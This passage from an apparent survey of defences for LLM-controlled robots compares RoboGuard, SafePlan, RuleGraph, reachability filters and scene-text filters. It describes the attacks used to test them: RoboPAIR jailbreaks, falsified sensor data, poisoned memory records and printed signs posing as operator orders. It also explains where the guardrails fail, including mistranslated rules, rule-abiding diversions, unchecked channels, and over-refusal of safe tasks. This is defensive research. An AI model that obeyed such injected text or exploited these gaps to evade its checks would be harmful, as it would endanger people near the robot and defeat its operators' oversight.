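The prefix, the flag and the record are unlikely to fail independently, because GPT-4o interprets all three. Text that gets the model to follow a false instruction will probably also stop it from recognizing the instruction as an attack. The collision rule covers only collisions, but it uses different information and no language model, so its mistakes should be largely unrelated to GPT-4o's.

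An average over several kinds of attack can hide such a gap. Suppose half of all attacks order a crash and half are hijackings, and the robot halts whenever the flag is set. If the flag misses 70% of each kind, and the collision rule stops every crash but no hijackings, the two layers together will miss 35% of attacks. An attacker who knows about the gap will use only hijackings, and 70% of those will succeed.

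Several defences can also fail at once because none of them checks the text that carries the attack. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026) tested software agents with memory, using hostile text that reached the model when the agent retrieved a stored document. Without a defence, 88.6% of attacks succeeded. Two input filters made no changes in any session, because the hostile text didn't pass through them. A small language model did examine the retrieved text, but it flagged none of 360 hostile retrievals. Stronger wording in the prompt lowered the average success rate to 77.8%, but the whole reduction came from a single model, and seven of the nine models gained no protection.

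An attacker could similarly exploit the robot's record of past steps. The collision rule doesn't use this record, and the security prefix warns GPT-4o about the human instruction but doesn't mention the record.

### Layers measured one at a time

Studies in 2026 began to test each layer of defense separately. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) inserts one guardrail at a time into otherwise unchanged robot software, at the perception, planning or control stage, so any difference in the results comes from the guardrail. Unexpectedly, guardrails that had inspected only text became consistently worse at stopping attacks when they also received the robot's camera image.

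In *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) separately measured the first part of their system, which decides whether to accept a command before the robot plans anything. It accepted none of 100 unsafe commands and 77 of 83 safe ones. They give only a qualitative description of how well the monitor that watches the physical robot as it moves worked. The middle part of their system applies formal rules to whole plans, which is a separate kind of defence.

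The most detailed measurements come from a drone simulation. Homaei, Emami and colleagues (2026), in *Defense-in-Depth at the Perception-Reasoning Interface of LLM-Centric Agentic UAV Swarms*, simulated three drones collecting data from twenty ground sensors. The drones fly fixed routes, and a language model, Qwen3 8B, reads a report on each sensor and chooses which sensors to serve. The attacker falsifies numbers in the reports. This is not prompt injection, but the false data enters the prompt at the same point as a navigator's observations.

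Homaei and colleagues built five layers:

- An integrity check verifies a digital signature on each report and rejects physically impossible values.
- A consistency check compares the reported signal loss and battery level with predictions from the drones' routes and past service.
- A queue check rejects changes in a sensor's backlog that no realistic flow of data could produce.
- A schedule check redirects a drone when a sensor has waited too long, without trying to detect an attack.
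- A fallback hands control to a simple scheduler with no language model when rejections persist. This layer also keeps a tamper-evident log.

They ran each condition 30 times with matched random events. Cost is the number of data packets lost, including failed transmissions, and control is the share of decisions in which the drones did exactly what the attacker wanted.

| Layers active | Cost | Attacker's control |
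|---|---|---|
| None, no attack | 39.9 | – |
| None | 125.0 | 6.6% |
| Integrity check | 224.0 | 0.1% |
| Integrity check and fallback | 89.4 | 0.2% |
| Schedule check | 93.1 | 6.9% |
| Integrity and schedule checks | 165.5 | 0.0% |

The integrity check stopped the attacker almost completely but made the mission go worse than it did with no defence. Whenever the check rejected a report, the system reused the last accepted one. Under constant attack that report was never updated, so the model kept planning for a situation that no longer existed. The schedule check did not reduce the attacker's control, but it removed 37.5% of the performance loss by limiting how long any sensor could go without a visit.

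Ranking these two layers by attack success rate would have put them in the wrong order for anyone who cares about the mission. Homaei and colleagues tested only this one way of replacing a rejected report, so a better substitute might make the integrity check useful by itself.

In their tests, some layers also added no benefit to the others. Against an attacker who controls the software that writes and signs the reports, the integrity check alone made no significant difference. With the consistency check and the fallback added, the cost was 89.6, and switching on the remaining two layers left it unchanged in every run. The queue check is meant for a subtler attacker who falsifies only the backlogs, but that attacker had to make such small changes to avoid detection that they did no measurable damage.

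None of the five layers identified the false entry that the attacker planted in the model's record of past decisions. The attacker controlled 1.6% of decisions, more than in any other attack on the full system, although the mission cost didn't rise.

Running all five layers without an attack raised the cost by 2.7% and added about an eighth of a millisecond to each decision. The defence on Zhang and colleagues' robot added 1 to 1.5 seconds per decision in simulation. Checks in ordinary code are fast enough to run at every step, but the system also needs a good response when a check fails. The red-can robot asks GPT-4o again with the hostile instruction still in the prompt, and it gives up the mission after three failed retries, which may be the attacker's goal.

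## Checking a robot's plan against safety rules

A collision check can confirm that a doorway is clear, but it can't detect that a robot parked there would block a fire exit. Detecting that requires knowing what the doorway is for and what the robot will do next, so a safety check needs a description of the scene and the whole plan. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents such a check, RoboGuard, which examines the language model's plan before the robot carries it out. In the main test, 92.3% of attacks led the robot to carry out a harmful plan without RoboGuard, compared with 2.3% with it.

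### A model that never receives the instruction

The robot's designer gives RoboGuard a list of the robot's commands and some safety rules in ordinary language. The main tests used three rules: respect privacy, don't physically harm anyone, and avoid hazardous areas. As the robot works, it builds a map of places and objects, with links showing which places connect and where the robot can reach each object.

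A language model (GPT-4o in the tests) then works out what each rule means in the current scene. Ravichandran and colleagues call it the "root-of-trust LLM", after the security term for a component that everything else relies on. It receives the rules, the commands and the map but never the user's instruction, so hostile text in the instruction can't mislead it, though such text could mislead the model that flagged attacks on the red-can robot. This protection holds even if the operator is the attacker, because the rules come from the designer.

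The protected model writes its output in linear temporal logic (LTL), a notation for statements about the order of events. LTL adds a few operators to the usual "and", "or" and "not" (¬), among them G for "always", F for "eventually" and U for "until". For example:

- G(¬goto(corridor_2)) means that the robot must never go to corridor 2, perhaps because it is blocked.
- G(goto(exit_1) → F(¬goto(exit_1))) means that whenever the robot goes to exit 1, it must eventually do something other than go there. RoboGuard uses this form for places that the robot may pass through but not obstruct.
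- ¬goto(lab) U goto(office) means that the robot must stay out of the lab until it has gone to the office.

RoboGuard joins the formulas for all the rules with "and" (∧):

φ = φ(1) ∧ φ(2) ∧ … ∧ φ(n)

### One plan through the check

The second stage uses ordinary software and no language model. The software turns φ into an automaton, a set of states with fixed rules for moving between them, and runs the plan through it one command at a time. The plan passes if the automaton ends in an accepting state.

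The automaton for the first two formulas above needs three states: "clear", "must leave" (the robot has gone to the exit) and "broken" (it has gone to the corridor). Only "clear" is accepting.

| Plan | State after each command | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lobby, exit 1 | Clear, must leave | Rejected |
| Lobby, exit 1, lobby | Clear, must leave, clear | Accepted |
| Corridor 2, lobby | Broken, broken | Rejected |

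The first plan fails only because it ends at the exit. In the third, no later command can undo the visit to the corridor.

Ravichandran and colleagues describe this stage as following the proposed plan as closely as the safety rules allow, but their published algorithm returns a plan unchanged if it passes and returns only the safety formula if it fails. It would not repair the first plan by adding the trip back to the lobby. If an attacker adds one forbidden stop to a legitimate instruction, the robot may therefore drop the legitimate part too.

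The formulas also refer to commands rather than positions. In the planner's interface, "goto" finds its own route, and "inspect" drives the robot to the object. A ban on goto(corridor_2) would not by itself keep the robot from crossing the corridor on the way to somewhere else. A plan that ended by inspecting something next to exit 1 would satisfy the second formula even though the robot was still in the doorway. The designer can close these gaps by passing the bans to the route-finding software and writing formulas about where the robot is.

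### Attacks in simulation and on a real robot

RoboGuard's tests used seven harmful behaviours: finding the worst place to set off a bomb, blocking an emergency exit, looking for a weapon, knocking a shelf onto someone, entering a danger zone, secretly watching someone and driving into someone. Ravichandran and colleagues wrote ten versions of each and ran all 70 in three kinds of simulated environment (small indoor, large indoor and outdoor), for 210 evaluations per attack. They based the maps on real buildings and grounds and varied them at random. The planner and the protected model both ran on GPT-4o.

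The strongest attack was RoboPAIR, in which one language model repeatedly rewrites a prompt until the robot's planner complies. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded.

| Attack | No guardrail | RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Request in a fixed template | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| RoboPAIR, prepared on the unguarded robot | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| RoboPAIR with the guardrail's verdicts | – | 2.5% |
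| The same, plus the map | – | 2.9% |
| The same as the verdicts-only attack, plus the rules and formulas | – | 3.8% |
| RoboPAIR with all of this information | – | 5.2% |

The last four attacks are adaptive. Ravichandran and colleagues call the final one "white-box", though the attacker could see the guardrail's internal state but not the weights of any model. More information helped the attacker, but even the last attack succeeded in only about 11 of 210 evaluations.

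RoboPAIR ran for only five rounds per prompt, while the attacks that Chen and colleagues used to test SecPO made up to 800 attempts. A longer search might find more of the hazards that the formulas miss.

The physical trials used a Clearpath Jackal, a wheeled robot with a camera and a LiDAR. All 35 RoboPAIR attacks succeeded without RoboGuard, and none succeeded with it. With only 35 trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 8%. In one trial, the attacker wanted the robot to hit a person, but the robot's map didn't include any people yet, so RoboGuard allowed it to explore. Once the robot detected a person, the protected model wrote a new formula that kept the robot away.

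RoboGuard blocked none of the safe tasks, in simulation or on the Jackal. Each setting had only ten safe tasks, such as inspecting a plant, counting chairs or checking whether a door was closed, and most did not require the robot to approach anyone. In one published example from the attack tests, the protected model banned every place where a person was standing, using formulas that would also have stopped the robot from delivering a parcel to any of those people.

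A designer can reduce this caution by changing the rules. In a simulated disaster, Ravichandran and colleagues replaced the three rules with one about hazards and one against obstructing first responders, which let the robot check on injured people. Across this scenario and a construction one, RoboPAIR's success rate fell from 97.5% to 2.5%, again with no loss on safe tasks.

Each check took one language-model call and about 4,300 tokens, while an adaptive attack took 15 calls and 20,000 to 53,000 tokens. Ravichandran and colleagues see this difference as an extra burden on attackers, but an attacker may be able to reuse a prompt that works, while the operator has to run the check every time. Time may matter more than tokens on a moving robot. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* reports that an agent with RoboGuard took 2.77 times as long as one without a guardrail.

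In that benchmark, published in October 2026, RoboGuard was also much less effective than in the original tests. Across five jailbreak attacks on a GPT-4o planner, 82.05% of attempts got past the guardrail and 23.85% ended in the hazard. The gap suggests that replanning often prevented harm after RoboGuard initially missed the violation. The tasks and attacks differed from the original ones, so the results aren't directly comparable, but an operator should not expect the original 2.3% in a new setting.

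### What the guarantee covers

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the second stage always returns a plan that satisfies φ, whatever the planner proposed. The proof does not cover whether φ is the right formula. A plan that satisfies φ can still do harm if the designer left out a rule, the map is wrong, or the protected model mistranslated a rule.

The three standard rules cover privacy, injury and hazardous areas. None of them clearly covers damage to property or misleading behaviour, which both appear in the harmful orders that Lyu and colleagues wrote for *BadNAVer*. A designer can add rules, but has to anticipate each kind of harm before an attacker tries it.

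The protected model also gets its information about the scene only from the map, so it can't ban driving towards a person the robot hasn't detected. False text in the surroundings can put wrong information into the map. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that a badly corrupted map would cause safety failures.

Translation is the weak point with the most evidence. In the office-building tests, RoboPAIR succeeded in 4.3% of cases when the protected model reasoned step by step before writing its formulas, and in 12.8% when it wrote them directly. The rate was 25.7% when the model wrote them directly and its output was also more random. Ravichandran and colleagues attribute RoboGuard's failures to missing or inadequate formulas, for instance when the model had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon.

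In *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots*, Taheri, Taban and colleagues (2026) found the same cause when they tested RoboGuard on longer household tasks. In one task, the attacker wanted the robot to leave an oven running with its door open. The protected model wrote the rule G(¬switchoff(oven)), which forbids turning the oven off, so the second stage approved the dangerous plan.

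In another of their examples, the attacker wanted a carbon monoxide detector moved to a closet shelf, where it would no longer work. The protected model's rules banned switching the detector off but not moving it, and required it to end up on the shelf. This is puzzling, because a model that never receives the instruction should have no information about where the attacker wants the detector. Taheri and colleagues don't explain the requirement. The scene description might have suggested the shelf, or their version of RoboGuard might have let part of the instruction through.

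### Diversions that break no rule

RoboGuard compares a robot's plan with the designer's rules, not with what the owner wanted. If an attacker changed a delivery robot's destination to the office next door, or added a pointless stop at an empty meeting room, RoboGuard would approve the plan because neither change invades anyone's privacy, hurts anyone or takes the robot into danger. All seven behaviours in its tests were harmful orders, so the low attack success rates apply to jailbreaks and can't be extended to hijackings like these.

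A designer could rule out some diversions in advance, for example by banning the robot from leaving its floor. But no general rule can distinguish the right office from the wrong one. To do that, the check needs a trusted record of the robot's task.

*AuthGuard-R* (2026) describes a defence that uses such a record. It compares the planner's output with a digitally signed mission and rejects actions outside that mission, even if they are safe. In one experiment, a language model wrote hostile text and refined it using the planner's responses. The planner's actions violated the mission in 36 of 60 trials, including all ten attempts to raise a parameter, eight of ten to widen the area of operation and six of ten to replace the goal. The check rejected all 36 violations, and all 86 when a second experiment with fixed attacks is included.

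The attacker in this experiment adapted to the planner but, judging by the description, not to the check. If hostile text changes the mission before the owner signs it, the check will enforce the changed version. A signed mission is most useful against text that arrives after signing, or through a channel the owner doesn't control.

### Enforcing the user's own constraints

*SELP*, a system presented in 2025 by Wu, Xiong and colleagues, also uses temporal logic, but applies it to the user's command. A drone might be told to visit every room on two floors without entering the black room before the orange one. SELP has a language model paraphrase the command 20 times and translate each paraphrase into linear temporal logic (LTL) ten times. Software then groups logically equivalent formulas and selects the largest group. This vote raised translation accuracy on the drone tasks from 88.4% to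 98.0%.

SELP then enforces the formula while the planner is generating the plan, whereas RoboGuard checks a finished plan. In a published example of SELP, the planner gives landmark A a probability of 0.75 as the next stop, B 0.19 and D 0.04. Going to A first would make the formula impossible to satisfy, so SELP sets A's probability to zero and rescales the others to 0.76 for B and 0.16 for D, with the small remainder spread over other landmarks. As a result, the planner never completes a forbidden step.

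On 500 drone tasks, 95.2% of SELP's plans satisfied every constraint, compared with 37.6% for GPT-4 and 84.4% for Safety Chip. Safety Chip is an earlier system that prompts the model to try again after a violation. Without the enforcement step, 80.8% of SELP's plans satisfied every constraint. SELP took 6.4 seconds on average to plan, compared with 28.1 seconds for Safety Chip.

Wu and colleagues tested no attacks, and "safety" in their results means obedience to the command. If the command contains hostile text, SELP will translate that text into logic and enforce it reliably. If the hostile text reaches only the planner, SELP could still enforce a constraint that an honest owner gave earlier. Its voting method might also improve RoboGuard's translations, except where most samples contain the same misunderstanding.

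### Screening the request before planning

The team that built the pre-execution safety gate had earlier developed *SafePlan* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2025). It uses a language model to check the user's request against the law and social values, then against the organisation's rules, and finally for harm to particular people. If the request passes, the model lists conditions that must hold before, during and after each action. A second model uses the list to write the robot's code, and another check compares the code with the list.

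SafePlan presents these checks in formal logic, but uses the logic as a structured prompt that a language model is supposed to follow. No solver verifies the result, so SafePlan has no proof like RoboGuard's. The first check also exposes the model that makes the safety decision directly to hostile text, because the model has to read the request.

Obi and colleagues tested the first check on 494 unsafe and 127 safe requests. With GPT-4o, the check cut acceptance of unsafe requests from 74.3% to 6.3%, but it also cut acceptance of safe ones from 100% to 61.4%. For navigation alone, the robot would have accepted 4.6% of unsafe requests and only 43.8% of safe ones. An operator whose robot refuses more than half of its ordinary trips will probably switch the check off. The unsafe requests in this test were also stated openly rather than disguised by an attacker.

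### Checking where the robot could end up

Reachability filters ignore language altogether. They calculate every position that the robot could reach over the next few steps, allowing for errors in its movement, and reject the plan if any of those positions overlaps an obstacle. Hafez, Naderi Akhormeh and colleagues (2025), in *Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis*, model the movement as

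x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k)) + w(k)

where x(k) is the robot's position and heading at step k, u(k) is the command and w(k) is a random error within known limits. The filter doesn't need an exact model f of the robot. It estimates the effect of each command from 600 steps of recorded driving and widens the result to allow for uncertainty.

Suppose the plan is to drive 0.5 m in each of three steps, with an error of up to 0.05 m per step. The robot will stop somewhere between 1.35 and 1.65 m ahead. If there is a box 1.6 m away, the plan fails the check, even though the robot would be expected to stop 10 cm short. The filter then tries to adjust the commands. If it can't find a safe version in time, the robot falls back on its previous safe plan, which ends in a stop.

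Hafez and colleagues had GPT-4o drive a simulated TurtleBot3 and a small model car, and report no collisions. Checking a plan took 0.04 seconds with three obstacles and three steps, and 0.22 seconds with five obstacles and ten steps. Looking several steps ahead let the TurtleBot3 pass within 0.1 m of obstacles, whereas a filter that looked only one step ahead needed 0.5 m of clearance. The safety guarantee assumes that obstacles stand still and that the robot senses all of them at once, so it does not cover a corridor full of people.

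A filter based on distances also can't enforce a rule that depends on what objects mean. Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* with tasks such as driving through a line of traffic cones that closed off an area. In 30 simulated runs with an unsafe goal, a filter that only avoided obstacles prevented none of the violations.

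In its developers' tests, CORE prevented 93.3%. An image-processing model works out from the camera view which areas are unsafe, and a controller then changes the robot's motion as little as possible to keep it out of them. On a four-legged Spot robot, CORE handled 86.6% of 30 safe and unsafe runs correctly, with most failures caused by errors in locating or recognising objects. Unlike RoboGuard, CORE needs no map in advance, but the model that writes its rules uses the same scene as the robot. The tests did not include hostile text in that scene.

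### Completing only the safe part of an instruction

RoboGuard and SafePlan can each reject a whole task because of one bad step. Taheri and colleagues designed RuleGraph, released in October 2026, to drop the harmful part and finish the rest. It works in five steps:

1. A language model turns six general principles into rules for the current scene, in plain language and without the user's instruction.
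2. Another call splits the instruction into parts. A judge marks each part as legitimate or not, and also looks for parts that are harmless alone but dangerous together.
3. The system writes a goal from the legitimate parts and checks that the goal itself is safe.
4. For each relevant rule, a separate planner writes a plan that reaches the goal, and a judge checks it against that rule. The planner can revise its plan up to six times.
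5. The system merges the plans in pairs, checking each merged plan against the combined rules, until one plan satisfies them all.

Like RoboGuard, RuleGraph generates its rules without access to the instruction. It also withholds the planner's explanation from the judge, so a persuasive justification can't get an unsafe plan approved. But the model that judges the parts of the instruction must read them. Language models also decide whether a plan obeys the rules, while ordinary software checks only whether each action is physically possible.

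| System | What it checks | When | Does the check use the instruction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboGuard | Plan against the designer's rules | After each new plan | No |
| SELP | Each step against the user's constraints | While the planner writes | Yes |
| SafePlan | Request, then code | Before execution | Yes |
| Reachability filter | Possible positions against obstacles | Before each movement | No |
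| RuleGraph | Parts of the instruction, goal and plans | Before execution | Yes, except when writing rules |

Taheri and colleagues compared RuleGraph with RoboGuard, SafePlan and a simple alternative in which one language model judges a complete plan and has it revised. All ran on GPT-4o. The first task set was RoboGuard's 70 harmful prompts, strengthened with RoboPAIR. The second had 97 longer instructions, most of which mixed legitimate steps with one attack. The first three numeric columns give attack success rates, and the last gives the share of mixed instructions handled entirely correctly.

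| System | RoboGuard's tasks | Same tasks, adaptive attack | Mixed instructions | Mixed, handled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 98.57% | – | 100% | 0% |
| Single judge | 4.29% | 5.71% | 14.43% | 18.56% |
| RoboGuard | 5.71% | 10.00% | 9.28% | 16.49% |
| SafePlan | 2.86% | 8.57% | 5.15% | 19.59% |
| RuleGraph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 83.51% |

RuleGraph's advantage on mixed instructions is far too large to be due to chance. The ranking of the other systems is much less certain, since RoboGuard let through four of the 70 ordinary attacks and SafePlan two. A single judge with no formal logic did about as well as RoboGuard on RoboGuard's own tasks, which fits the finding that RoboGuard's failures come from translation, where the logic can't help. When Taheri and colleagues repeated this test with Gemini-3.1-flash-lite in place of GPT-4o, attacks succeeded 10.00% of the time against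 RoboGuard, 7.14% against SafePlan, 2.86% against the single judge and never against RuleGraph.

A robot that refused every order would get a perfect score on the 70 harmful prompts. Taheri and colleagues therefore also gave RuleGraph 40 safe instructions, and it completed all of them. They don't report the same test for the other systems. None of the 70 adaptive attacks on RuleGraph succeeded, but the true success rate of such attacks could still be as high as about 4%.

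The separate planners account for part of the result. When one planner handled all the rules at once, the attack success rate on mixed instructions rose from zero to 2.06%, and the share handled correctly fell from 83.51% to 67.01%. But separate planners also need many more language-model calls than RoboGuard, which needs one per check. With three relevant rules, RuleGraph has three starting plans and two mergers. Each of these five needs at least one call to write a plan and one to judge it, so this stage takes at least ten calls unless some plans are identical, and up to 70 if every plan needs all its revisions. Taheri and colleagues give no running times, and they tested plans in a symbolic simulation rather than on a moving robot.

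RuleGraph would probably not stop a harmless-looking diversion either. Its judge has instructions to reject a part only on positive evidence of harm. It would therefore accept an added stop at an empty meeting room as a legitimate errand, and the planners would find a safe way there.

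## Handling hostile text in the robot's surroundings

A hostile sign reaches the robot through its camera, so cleaning the operator's instruction does not remove the sign's text. Checking the finished plan helps only if the sign makes the robot's plan break a rule.

In their survey of robot security, Liu and colleagues distinguish reading a sign from giving it authority. An attack can succeed even when the camera works perfectly and the system reads every word correctly, because the system may mistakenly treat the words as an order.

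*CHAI* tested such signs on simulated drones, a driving agent and a real robotic vehicle. With an obstacle directly ahead of the real vehicle, GPT-4o generated a command to proceed in about 4% of cases without a hostile sign and in at least 87% with one. In one case, the model's explanation included a warning that moving forward could cause a collision, but it still generated the command because of the sign.

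Ignoring all signs would also be dangerous, because genuine ones warn of road works, wet paint and private land. *CHAI* points to videos of autonomous cars struggling with road workers who direct traffic with hand-held signs. Accepting signs only from known people could work in a household, but a robot on a public street can't have a list of everyone entitled to direct it.

Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, call this problem "trust boundary confusion". A robot can fail open by obeying a misleading sign or fail closed by ignoring a genuine warning. Most of the seven models they tested could read text in images well but did not make sensible decisions about it. Without a defence, GPT-5 followed none of the misleading text and only 3.7% of the helpful text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed misleading text slightly more often than helpful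 text (11.5% against 9.3%). A low attack success rate may therefore mean only that a model ignores signs.

### Noticing a sign and obeying it

Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, measured the two steps separately. They photographed a real table with fruit, vegetables and coloured baskets, and asked three models to plan how a robot arm should sort the items. A printed note lay on the table. Attack success was close to the product of two probabilities:

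P(success) ≈ P(mention) × P(obey | mention)

P(mention) is the share of trials in which the model's written reasoning refers to the note, and P(obey | mention) is the share of those trials in which the model does what the attacker wants. Their product is the attack's success rate, which was 27% for GPT-4o (0.351 × 0.767). Gemini 2.5 Flash mentioned the note more often (52.1%) but obeyed it less often when it did (56.4%), for a success rate of 29%. Qwen3-VL-32B mentioned the note in 24.2% of trials and obeyed it in 20.7% of those, so the attack succeeded only 5% of the time.

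A friendly note with no instruction never produced the attacker's result, so the content of the hostile notes did the damage.

Attacks succeeded more often when the operator gave more detailed commands. The success rate rose from 19.2% to 31.8% for GPT-4o and from 21.3% to 41.2% for Gemini when the command spelled out the whole sorting rule instead of naming only the basket.

### Removing or ignoring scene text

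Samarakoon and colleagues tried three defences. The first added a warning to the prompt that the model should ignore instructions in the scene. The second called the same model again to compare the plan with the original command, and this call could correct the plan. The third used text-recognition software to find printed text and cover it with a plain colour. The table shows attack success rates.

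| Model | No defence | Warning | Second check | Text covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27.0% | 6.7% | 4.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29.4% | 0.3% | 2.9% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 5.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The warning was less reliable for GPT-4o, which still followed two of the notes every time the command included the full sorting rule. The second check used the same picture, including the note, so the checking model could make the same mistake as the planner.

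Covering the text stopped the attack in all 5,400 trials. These trials repeated 540 different combinations of model, note, command and table layout ten times each, so the evidence is narrower than 5,400 distinct cases would provide. The notes also lay flat at a fixed spot under an overhead camera, which makes text easy for software to recognize.

The defences did no harm on this benchmark, where no task required the robot to read, but Samarakoon and colleagues warn that they might in a warehouse or on tasks that involve medicine labels. They do not report how often the defences make a robot miss genuine signs. A navigator that covers all text would miss every genuine sign, including "road closed".

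A more selective filter covers only suspicious text. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Devil in the Lens*, built one for smart glasses, which can give directions to people with impaired vision. Text-recognition software finds the text in an image, and a small language model scores how likely each piece is to be a hostile instruction, from 0 to 1. The filter blurs any text that scores above 0.7 before the main model receives the image.

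The filter was tested on twelve models with photographs taken through real glasses. One task was to tell the wearer which way the exit was. Attacks on this task succeeded on average 37% of the time without the filter and 3% with it. For the most vulnerable model, Qwen3-VL-235B, the rate fell from 100% to 11.5%.

Li and colleagues describe the filter's effect on ordinary use as limited but don't report how many genuine signs it blurred. This number matters for navigation because real signs are often commands. A filter that processes the words "no entry" without any information about the street has little basis for classifying the sign as hostile or genuine.

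Another, gentler method was tested on two models. It compares the model's internal features for the image and a blurred copy, then weakens only those that differ unusually. On the exit task, it cut attack success with Llama-3.2-11B from 34.6% to 7.6%, the same as blurring alone.

General-purpose safety filters have done much worse. Li, Kang and colleagues (2025) studied "indirect environmental jailbreaks", in which text in a simulated room leads a robot to plan something harmful, in *The Shawshank Redemption of Embodied AI*. Their attack succeeded in 75% of cases without a defence, 52% with the Qwen3Guard filter and 65% with another defence, SAP. They tested other people's defences with their own strongest attack, whereas the two teams that reported near-zero attack success tested defences they had chosen or built themselves.

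### Judging signs instead of deleting them

Chang and colleagues designed a defence that tries to let the robot keep using helpful signs. One model call lists all the text and symbols in the image. A second compares them with the user's instruction and classifies them as helpful or misleading, using safety rules for that setting. A third writes the plan, following either the sign or the user.

Their most detailed comparison used an image-editing agent built on GPT-4o. Helpful text included copyright notices, and misleading text asked for unwanted edits. The table averages their results over seven ways of presenting the text.

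| Defence | Misleading text followed | Helpful text followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 50.4% |
| Text-recognition software | 2.4% | 30.3% |
| Transcription by a language model | 4.8% | 71.7% |
| Removing all embedded instructions | 0% | 0% |
| Listing, then judging | 2.2% | 93.3% |

Removing all scene text scores best in the first column, but the second column shows the drawback, which most tests of scene-text defences leave out.

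The defence needs both the listing step and the judging step. When Chang and colleagues used only the listing step, Gemini 2.5 Pro followed misleading text in 36.0% of cases, up from 5.5% with no defence, because the step drew attention to the text without judging it. With only the judging step, it followed almost no helpful text. With both, it followed 0.7% of misleading text and all helpful text. The weakest model, DeepSeek-VL-7B, followed only 38% of helpful text even with both steps.

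Less is known about robots than these percentages suggest. Chang and colleagues count text as followed when the plan moves closer to the text's goal than to the user's, which doesn't establish that a robot would finish the job safely. They got similar results in a broader test that included robot manipulation, but their driving, drone and robot-arm demonstrations are single cases. In the driving demonstration, the undefended model drove past a "road closed" sign, while the defended model stopped. In another, the undefended model turned because of a billboard, while the defended model kept going.

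Hostile text can also fool the judge, because the listing step copies it from the image into the judge's text prompt, where it can act as an ordinary prompt injection. Chang and colleagues noticed this with one type of wording, and they discuss adaptive attacks without reporting a success rate for them. The defence was much weaker against images altered pixel by pixel to attack a particular model, with between 34% and 56% of those attacks still succeeding. It also needs three model calls in a row, which could be too slow for a moving car.

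A wrong verdict has serious consequences in this design. If the judge decides that a sign is helpful, the planner drops the user's instruction and works only from the sign.

### Labelling text with its source

A sign would be less dangerous if it could never gain that much control. Liu and colleagues argue in their survey that each piece of information should reach the planner with a record of its source, that source's authority, whether the information is intact, how recent it is and which actions it may influence. They give no measurements of such a system.

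Software has to label text by the channel it came through, not by its wording. In the sorting test on GPT-4o and Gemini, the most successful notes were written as if they came from an operator, a safety system or the robot's own software. They succeeded in 57% to 80% of trials, depending on the model and command. Notes that looked like ordinary place labels never succeeded. If software labels everything from the camera as text from an unknown person, a printed claim of authority doesn't change that label.

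A label in a prompt is only text, so a model can ignore it. The kind of training Chen and colleagues developed for software agents could make models follow such labels more reliably. A stronger measure is to keep untrusted text out of model calls that don't need it.

In *When Prompts Control Robots*, Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026) tested giving each robot its own model call, using teams of simulated kitchen robots run by GPT-4o-mini. Normally, one call chose the next action for every robot. In that setup, when hostile text appeared in the first robot's observations, the second robot carried out at least one harmful action in three of five runs, although its own observations were clean. When each robot had its own call, this happened in none of five runs.

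With so few runs, that difference alone could be chance. But in an earlier set with the shared call, the second robot was affected in all five runs, and in five three-robot runs with separate calls, the two clean robots stayed unaffected. The order of robots in the prompt also mattered, since hostile text affected only those listed after the one that had received it.

Separate calls did not protect the robot that read the text. The team still completed half of the attacker's actions, down from 90%. The robots also still shared a planner and a memory. In three of the five runs with separate calls, the planner put harmful steps on the second robot's list, but that robot ignored them because they conflicted with its main task. Nagaraja and colleagues therefore recommend that nothing else in the prompt be able to change the task description.

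They also wrote twelve messages to get around the separation. Eleven failed, though they tried each of those only once. The twelfth entered the shared memory in all five runs and led to a harmful action in one, after the robot had finished its task. Ending the run as soon as the task was complete would probably have prevented the action.

The researchers inserted the hostile text directly into the robots' observations instead of capturing it with a camera. They also didn't test how the robots handled genuine signs.

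### What a "road closed" sign may change

Limits on authority can be written into ordinary software. Suppose a delivery robot has to take medicine to a clinic 400 m away. Its designer gives each source a different set of permissions:

| Source | Destination | Safety rules | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer | No | Yes | No |
| Operator | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sign in the street | No | No | Only by closing a street for a limited time |

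The software then calculates

route = shortest path to g in M − C that satisfies φ

where g is the destination, φ is the set of safety rules, M is the map and C is the set of streets that signs have closed. A language model reads the sign and fills in a form with a single field, the name of the street. Ordinary code adds the street to C and does the rest.

When the robot comes to a "road closed" sign, it adds the street to C and finds another route, which is 650 m long. It still goes to the clinic and keeps off the tram line. If the sign also gave a new destination, the form would have no field for it.

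Under this rule, a sign can remove some of the robot's options but can't add new ones. In a simulated test in *CHAI*, a sign on a hazardous rooftop labeled the rooftop safe, and the drone went there in 92% of runs. With the rule, that sign would have no effect. The robot would also ignore some genuine signs, such as one that directs robots onto a path they normally may not use.

The rule still fails if the closure is false. Suppose the only other route to the clinic is 2.6 km long and the battery lasts for 2 km. The robot ends up stranded with the medicine, although its destination never changed and it broke no safety rule. A designer could prevent this by requiring confirmation for any detour that adds more than 300 m. But even a short detour can be harmful, because an attacker who chooses which streets to close partly controls the route and could send the robot down an alley where a thief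 is waiting.

Enough false closures will leave the robot with no route. Li, Kang and colleagues consider this kind of refusal as serious as a jailbreak. In their simulations, Qwen3-VL produced a successful plan for 60% of legitimate tasks, but hostile text cut that share to 14%. A defence that makes a robot stop whenever it is in doubt would help an attacker who is trying to stop it.

### Checking a sign against other evidence

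Limiting who may give the robot orders doesn't protect it from false information about its surroundings, such as a false closure. In *Breaking Planner Integrity Boundary*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the planner's written description of its surroundings contains false statements. They left the user's instruction unchanged and assumed that the attacker could already alter part of the description.

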